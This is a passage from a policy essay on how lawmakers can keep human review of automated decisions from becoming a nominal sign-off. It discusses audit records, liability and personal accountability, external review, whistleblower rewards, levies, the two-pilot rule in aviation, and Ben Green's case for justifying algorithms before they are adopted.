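| Reviewers learn to recognise seeded cases | Real errors turn up in the sample of agreements |

To pass every check, a firm would need staff who had enough time, judged cases independently and caught errors they hadn't expected. That would cost most of what a real review costs. The regulator can keep its own costs down by starting with logs and payroll records, which are cheap to check, and seeding cases only where those look suspicious. It should also seed cases at a few firms chosen at random, because a careful cheat's logs will look normal.

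Sending 50 seeded cases to a small employer that makes 40 automated decisions a year wouldn't make sense. An auditor could instead read all 40 files in less than seven hours and question the person who made the decisions.

### What records an auditor needs

None of this works if the firm keeps only the final decision and a name. For each case, the law would have to require:

- the software's output, its version number and exactly what the reviewer could see;
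- the time when the reviewer opened the file and each document in it, saw the output and decided;
- any judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the output;
- the final decision, the reasons for it, and whether an override took effect;
- the result of any second review, appeal or complaint.

The auditor also needs each reviewer's hours, caseload, training, targets and pay rules, the results of seeded tests, and the dates testing stopped. The version number matters because an update can change the software's error rate, so an override rate that was reasonable before the update may be suspicious after it.

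Firms should create these records at the time of the decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* reports that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules in October, asked for records made at the time of what the human decision-maker actually considered. Colorado gives firms a reason to keep such records by listing the evidence that can rebut its presumption, but a firm that writes them only after a complaint can tailor them to it.

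A firm could also edit its logs. Sending a daily digital fingerprint of them to an outside body would make later changes detectable without handing over personal data. It wouldn't stop the firm from recording false times, so auditors would still need seeded cases and interviews.

The auditor, not the firm, should choose which cases to examine, and missing records should count against the firm. Otherwise, a company with embarrassing logs would benefit from losing them. Colorado's requirement to keep compliance records for three years would give an auditor enough time to compare a reviewer's decisions with later appeals, but only if those records included the reviewer's work as well as the software's.

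## Who should pay and answer for human review?

An auditor may prove that a company's reviewers miss half the errors, but the company keeps saving $9.8 million a year through nominal review unless somebody acts on the finding. Lawmakers can give people reasons to act by changing who pays for bad decisions, who answers for them and who does the reviewing.

### Liability for wrong decisions

A law could make the deployer compensate people for wrong decisions whether or not a human signed them. A signature would then be no defence, so firms would have no reason to pay for one. They would still pay for real review wherever it prevented enough errors to cover its cost.

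Suppose the example company's software makes errors that harm 10,000 people a year, and the company owes each of them $500. It can identify the riskiest fifth of its decisions, which contain 8,000 of the errors, and careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see. Reviewing that fifth costs $2 million and avoids $3.2 million in compensation. Reviewing the rest costs $8 million and avoids only $800,000. The company would therefore review 200,000 decisions properly and leave the other 800,000 to the software.

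When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal in the 1980s, the bank had to show that they were mistaken or lying. British banks could often insist that their systems didn't make mistakes, which left customers with the loss. The security engineer Ross Anderson, who studied these disputes, concluded that American banks had less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The two countries' banks differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that liability can improve a system without any rule about how many people must check it.

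Many automated decisions are harder to prove wrong than a disputed withdrawal, which the customer either made or didn't. A rejected job applicant can rarely prove that a fair process would have hired them. The people harmed also have to make a claim. If only one in 100 did, the example company would owe $50,000 a year and would have almost no reason to review anything. Courts could multiply each $500 award by 100 to make up for the missing claims, but few judges would give $50,000 to somebody wrongly refused a store card.

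Juries may also misplace blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault, as jurors would, for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system, which can't pay damages because it isn't a legal person. Participants then had to divide the fault again without the system. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they shifted some of that blame to the victim or the person using the AI.

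Suppose a juror finds the victim of a $100,000 loss blameless and the AI 20 percent at fault. If the juror then shifts half of the AI's share to the victim, the award falls to $90,000. In the few states that deny compensation to anyone even partly at fault, the victim gets nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so a victim could collect the full award from any one of them. In discrimination cases, Colorado's new Act will instead hold developers and deployers each responsible for their own share of the fault, which gives a deployer a reason to blame its vendor.

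The study didn't include an employee who reviews decisions. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so blaming the reviewer will often leave the firm owing the same amount. Blaming the reviewer matters more when a regulator, a prosecutor or an angry public wants somebody to punish.

### Personal accountability and the moral crumple zone

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines, and the manager who cut the review budget may have left before the company is fined. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The regime fits the preference for overall accountability that Alexander reported among financial regulators.

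In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also used the regime to fine its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready. An executive who could face such a fine has a personal reason to oppose cuts to review staff and to ask how many errors reviewers miss. But fines like Abarca's have been rare, so it is hard to tell how much the threat changes behaviour.

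Lawmakers can also place responsibility on a licensed professional, who risks losing the right to practise. A licence doesn't guarantee careful review, since the medical directors who signed Cigna's batch denials were doctors. The professional may also be blamed for a process they had little control over.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

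One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people's decisions had made their mistakes more likely.

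Technical standards can also push blame onto human operators. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. The rules had no category for a failure in the handover itself, so only the pilots could be at fault.

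People seem inclined to blame the human even without an official report. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. The researchers described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but didn't indicate which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. They probably did this because they saw the AI as less free to act otherwise. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, but the effect appeared in all four.

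A human-in-the-loop requirement could make this worse by giving people someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. The developer of the chatbot and the hospital that set the nurse's workload may escape attention.

Elish expects misplaced blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but its operators largely escaped blame. They had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

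Lawmakers should decide who is accountable before anything goes wrong. A law could require each deployer to name an executive who controls the review budget, the reviewers' targets and the choice of software. Otherwise, a firm could appoint a head of AI oversight who has no staff and no say over budget, targets or software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that responsibility can't be traced to a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it.

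Reviewers should still answer for what they control. A reviewer who had the authority, the information and ten minutes per case, but approved everything without reading it, would have little excuse.

### Reviewers the firm doesn't choose

Even a well-paid reviewer depends on the firm for income. External review partly solves this problem in American health insurance by having doctors who don't work for the insurer reconsider a refusal. Nick van Terheyden eventually overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for a blood test this way.

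California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) hires an outside company, Maximus, to provide the reviewers and passes the cost on to the health plans. The decisions bind the plans. DMHC resolved 3,477 of these cases in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. The reviewers overturned 51 percent of the refusals, the plans themselves reversed another 22 percent, and the reviewers upheld 27 percent. Patients normally have to complain to the plan before they can get an external review, so the plans had already had a chance to correct most of these refusals.

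The main weakness is that hardly anybody appeals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research group, covers plans sold on the federal insurance website, HealthCare.gov:

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of denied claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims denied for care within the plan's network | About 85 million | |
| Appeals to the insurer | At least 262,982 | About 1 in 320 |
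| Appeals to an outside reviewer | At least 5,881 | About 1 in 14,500 |

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many denials concern duplicate claims or missing paperwork that no doctor needs to judge. Only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave for denials were about medical necessity. If 5 percent of denied claims were denied for that reason, about one in 720 of them reached an outside reviewer, which is still very few.

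A spokesperson for the insurers' trade association told Axios that "an appeal is always available" (*ACA insurers deny 20% of claims*, 2025). But in a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

External review also does little to deter bad refusals when so few patients appeal, because an insurer that loses usually pays only what it already owed, plus the cost of the review. Some plans have been late in paying even that. DMHC fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for failing to reimburse patients and doctors on time after external reviews.

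A 2025 California bill would have fined a health plan if more than half of its external reviews in any one category of care ended with a refusal overturned or reversed. The plan would also have paid a penalty for each case above that level. In 2024 the figure across all plans was 73 percent, so many of them would have had to refuse less care or pay fines.

Overturn rates can be misleading, however. Maximus also reviews treatment disputes in California's workers' compensation system, which covers injuries at work. According to a May 2026 release from the state's Department of Industrial Relations, Maximus issued 152,351 decision letters in 2025 and overturned only 10.2 percent of treatment denials. Maximus's reviewers in this system rely mainly on a state schedule of treatment guidelines. The mix of cases also differs. *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from the industry research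 institute CWCI, identifies high-volume medical providers as a driver of disputes. The two overturn rates therefore don't prove that workers' compensation insurers make better decisions than health plans, although they may.

An AI regulator could avoid relying on appeals by having outside reviewers check a random sample of decisions. If they found ten harmful errors in 1,000 of the example company's decisions, the regulator could charge it for an estimated 10,000 errors in a million. Chance would often change the count by about three, and the charge by about a third, so a larger sample would be fairer. Reviewing 1,000 cases would cost about $10,000. The company would pay for its estimated errors even if nobody complained, but the people it harmed would get nothing unless the regulator also tried to find them.

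### Private suits and rewards for insiders

Colorado and California leave enforcement of their new AI laws to public officials. Biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas show what private suits might add. The Illinois law, passed in 2008, and the Texas law, passed in 2009, both restrict how companies collect fingerprints and face scans. People in Illinois can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, but in Texas only the attorney general can sue.

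The Texas attorney general brought the first case under that law in 2022. By then, people in Illinois had filed hundreds of suits, and Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle one of them. Texas eventually got $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, so a public enforcer can win large sums once it acts. Private lawyers are most useful in the years before then, when officials lack the staff or the will to bring a case.

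They also pursue the violations that pay best, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a company violates the law each time it scans a finger without consent. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Illinois lawmakers then limited damages to one award per person. A law that allowed $500 in damages for every nominal review could provoke a similar reaction from firms and legislators.

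People who don't suspect a violation won't sue, so enforcement depends on insiders as much as on lawyers. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the federal government and, if the case succeeds, receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. In the year to September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, and the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the Act, mostly from cases that whistleblowers had started. If the Justice Department declines to take over a case, the whistleblower's lawyers can continue it, so the Act gives enforcement more staff as well as more information.

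Lawsuits under the Act have already exposed nominal signatures. Lynn Szymoniak, a Florida lawyer, noticed suspicious signatures on mortgage papers while fighting her own foreclosure. Her suits became part of the 2012 settlement with the big mortgage companies, and she received $18 million. The government had a claim because it had insured many of the loans.

Most lenders and employers that use AI don't receive government money, so a new law would have to tie the reward to their fines. If the example company had to pay back the $9.8 million it saved, a 15 percent reward for the person who reported it would be about $1.5 million. That is roughly twelve years' pay at the $60 an hour the company spends on a reviewer. Each of the 88 reviewers it had let go would have a strong reason to report it. The two who remained might also do so if the law protected them from punishment for their part in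 the scheme.

Rewards can also cause problems. An insider could delay reporting fraud until the potential fine grows, and people could report honest disagreements about how to review a case as fraud. Lawmakers can discourage waiting by paying only the first person to report. Investigators would still have to separate fraud from disagreement, whether the public or the whistleblower's lawyers pay them.

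### A levy in place of a mandate

In practice, German firms can pay a levy instead of hiring the disabled workers the law requires. Employers with 20 or more staff must fill 5 percent of their jobs with severely disabled people, and pay monthly for each place they leave unfilled. The rate is highest for employers with no disabled staff. Paying doesn't legally cancel the duty to hire, but in 2023 lawmakers abolished the separate fine for missing the quota and raised the top rate of the levy.

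An employer with 100 staff needs five severely disabled employees. At the 2025 rates, employing none costs €815 a month for each of the five places, or €48,900 a year. Hiring one person reduces the rate to €405 a month for each of the other four, or €19,440 a year, which saves the employer €29,460 a year.

This is a strong incentive to hire somebody, but it could also make a nominal job worthwhile. An employee who works 18 hours a week can fill a place and, at the 2026 minimum wage, would cost the firm about €16,000 a year with social contributions, so the firm would come out ahead even if the person did nothing. Germany has some protection against this. A public authority certifies each person's disability, and severely disabled employees are hard to dismiss, so a nominal job could become a long commitment.

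The levy has not closed the gap. In recent years severely disabled people have held about 4.4 percent of the jobs the rule covers, and around a quarter of the employers have had no disabled staff. The money still helps disabled employees by paying for workplace equipment, wage subsidies and other support.

Japan has a similar system, and in 2018 the government discovered that its own ministries had inflated their counts of disabled employees. Roughly half of the about 6,900 that national agencies had reported shouldn't have counted, so the true share was about 1.2 percent of staff, not the reported 2.5 percent. Some agencies had counted people with poor eyesight without checking whether they met the legal definition. Unlike larger private firms, the ministries didn't have to pay a levy if they missed their quota, and nobody regularly inspected their records. So people may falsify an easy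 count even when no money is at stake, if missing the target would embarrass them.

The example company could avoid a levy on unreviewed AI decisions by doing a nominal review for 17 cents. If the levy were between 17 cents and the $10 cost of a real review, nominal review would be the cheapest option unless somebody checked the reviews. A levy below 17 cents would remove the incentive to fake reviews, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to pay for real ones.

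The state could instead charge for every automated decision, reviewed or not. Like Bahrain's flat fee for foreign workers, this would give firms no reason to fake human review. It also wouldn't reward them for real review, so the state would have to spend the money on independent reviewers. At $2 a decision, the example company would pay $2 million a year, enough to review 200,000 of its decisions at $10 each. The reviewers could concentrate on refusals, dismissals and other decisions that do the most harm.

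The other 800,000 people would get a human review only if they asked for it. That is reasonable if the purpose of review is to catch errors, since reviewers would go where errors are most common or costly. But if everyone who loses a job deserves a hearing from somebody who can understand their side, the arrangement is a poor one, because the firm would in effect have paid for permission to skip that hearing.

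### Why airliners still have two pilots

The rule that large airliners must have at least two pilots has lasted for decades under constant pressure to save money, even though automation already does much of the flying. Rules on crew size do change, though. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without one.

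An airline can't save much by employing a co-pilot who doesn't pay attention, because the co-pilot still needs a licence, training on the particular type of aircraft and regular simulator tests, and earns the same salary either way. A co-pilot also adds little to the cost of each passenger's flight, about $1.33 per hour in the air if the co-pilot costs $200 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers. By contrast, real review in the hypothetical AI example adds $10 to a decision that otherwise costs $1.

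Accidents also help sustain the rule, because a crash is impossible to hide and investigators can recover cockpit recordings. There are far fewer airlines than employers or lenders, so inspectors can know each one well. The pilots are also on the aircraft, which gives them a better reason to stay alert than most reviewers have.

Pilots also have strong unions. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*. Unions have an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but they also represent pilots when an airline or manufacturer wants to change the two-pilot rule. Clerks who approve benefit refusals rarely have such support.

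Manufacturers recently asked Europe for a partial exception that, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes it, would let one pilot fly during long periods of cruise while the other slept. The agency commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as normal operations. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the researchers couldn't sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits. According to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the risks included a pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated with nobody there to cross-check.

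The people who wanted to fly with one pilot had to show that it was safe, and they couldn't. The study did not prove that one pilot would be unsafe, and better technology could change the result. But a lender that replaces loan officers with software rarely faces a comparable burden of proof.

For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally need two. The exemption covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency withdrew it in September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A German report, *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), also mentions fatal accidents. Regulators can more easily check whether a cockpit has two people than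 whether one person has met every condition for flying alone, especially when private owners are spread across the country.

Two pilots can still fail together. Air France Flight 447 had three pilots on board, and two of them had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. The aviation rule has kept people in the cockpit, but it does not by itself keep them skilled enough to take over.

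### Green's case for justifying a system first

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, wants public agencies to carry a burden of proof like the one Europe's aircraft manufacturers faced. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that most evidence contradicts their basic assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm. He argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they shouldn't use at all.

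In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that such a program is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs a better safeguard than a judge who may not notice its influence.

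Human oversight can also protect the leaders who chose the system from blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators but admitted that the software misidentified people about 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors deserved more of the blame than the officers, because the chief and the vendors had decided to use the software.

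Green proposes a two-stage process. An agency would first publish a written case for the system. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need experiments showing that people could oversee the system, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes on each department's request.

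This would make leaders pay for evidence before they could save money on staff. It would also discourage nominal review, because an agency couldn't make a bad system acceptable by having someone sign off on its decisions. An accurate system that makes routine decisions might need little human involvement.

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but are less pessimistic. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks for ways to improve the reviewer's interface and working conditions. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Johann Laux focuses on the reviewer's institution, whose incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is real or ceremonial. Crootof and colleagues stress that people in the loop have several roles, so a reviewer who catches few errors may still give someone a fair hearing. Green himself thinks better design could help somewhat,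 for instance by asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would be harmful if it made an unjust system look respectable. This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks police shouldn't use facial recognition, however accurate it is. It is much weaker against software that checks whether a form is complete, where the main concern is accuracy.

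Green's proposal has practical weaknesses too. The agency that wants the system would write the case for it, and could produce a long report that nobody on the city council has time to read. Short experiments can't show how attentive staff will be after two years of working with nearly perfect software. He therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring oversight after adoption, which brings back the problem of who will check the monitoring.

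Private firms would need a different approval process, since no council votes on a bank's lending software. Crick reports that in September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough, and recommended prior approval for high-risk AI systems. A regulator would then have to decide how much a system can change before it needs approval again. Firms might delay fixing errors if every update required a new review. But without any further review, a bank could win approval for one version and run a very different one a year later.
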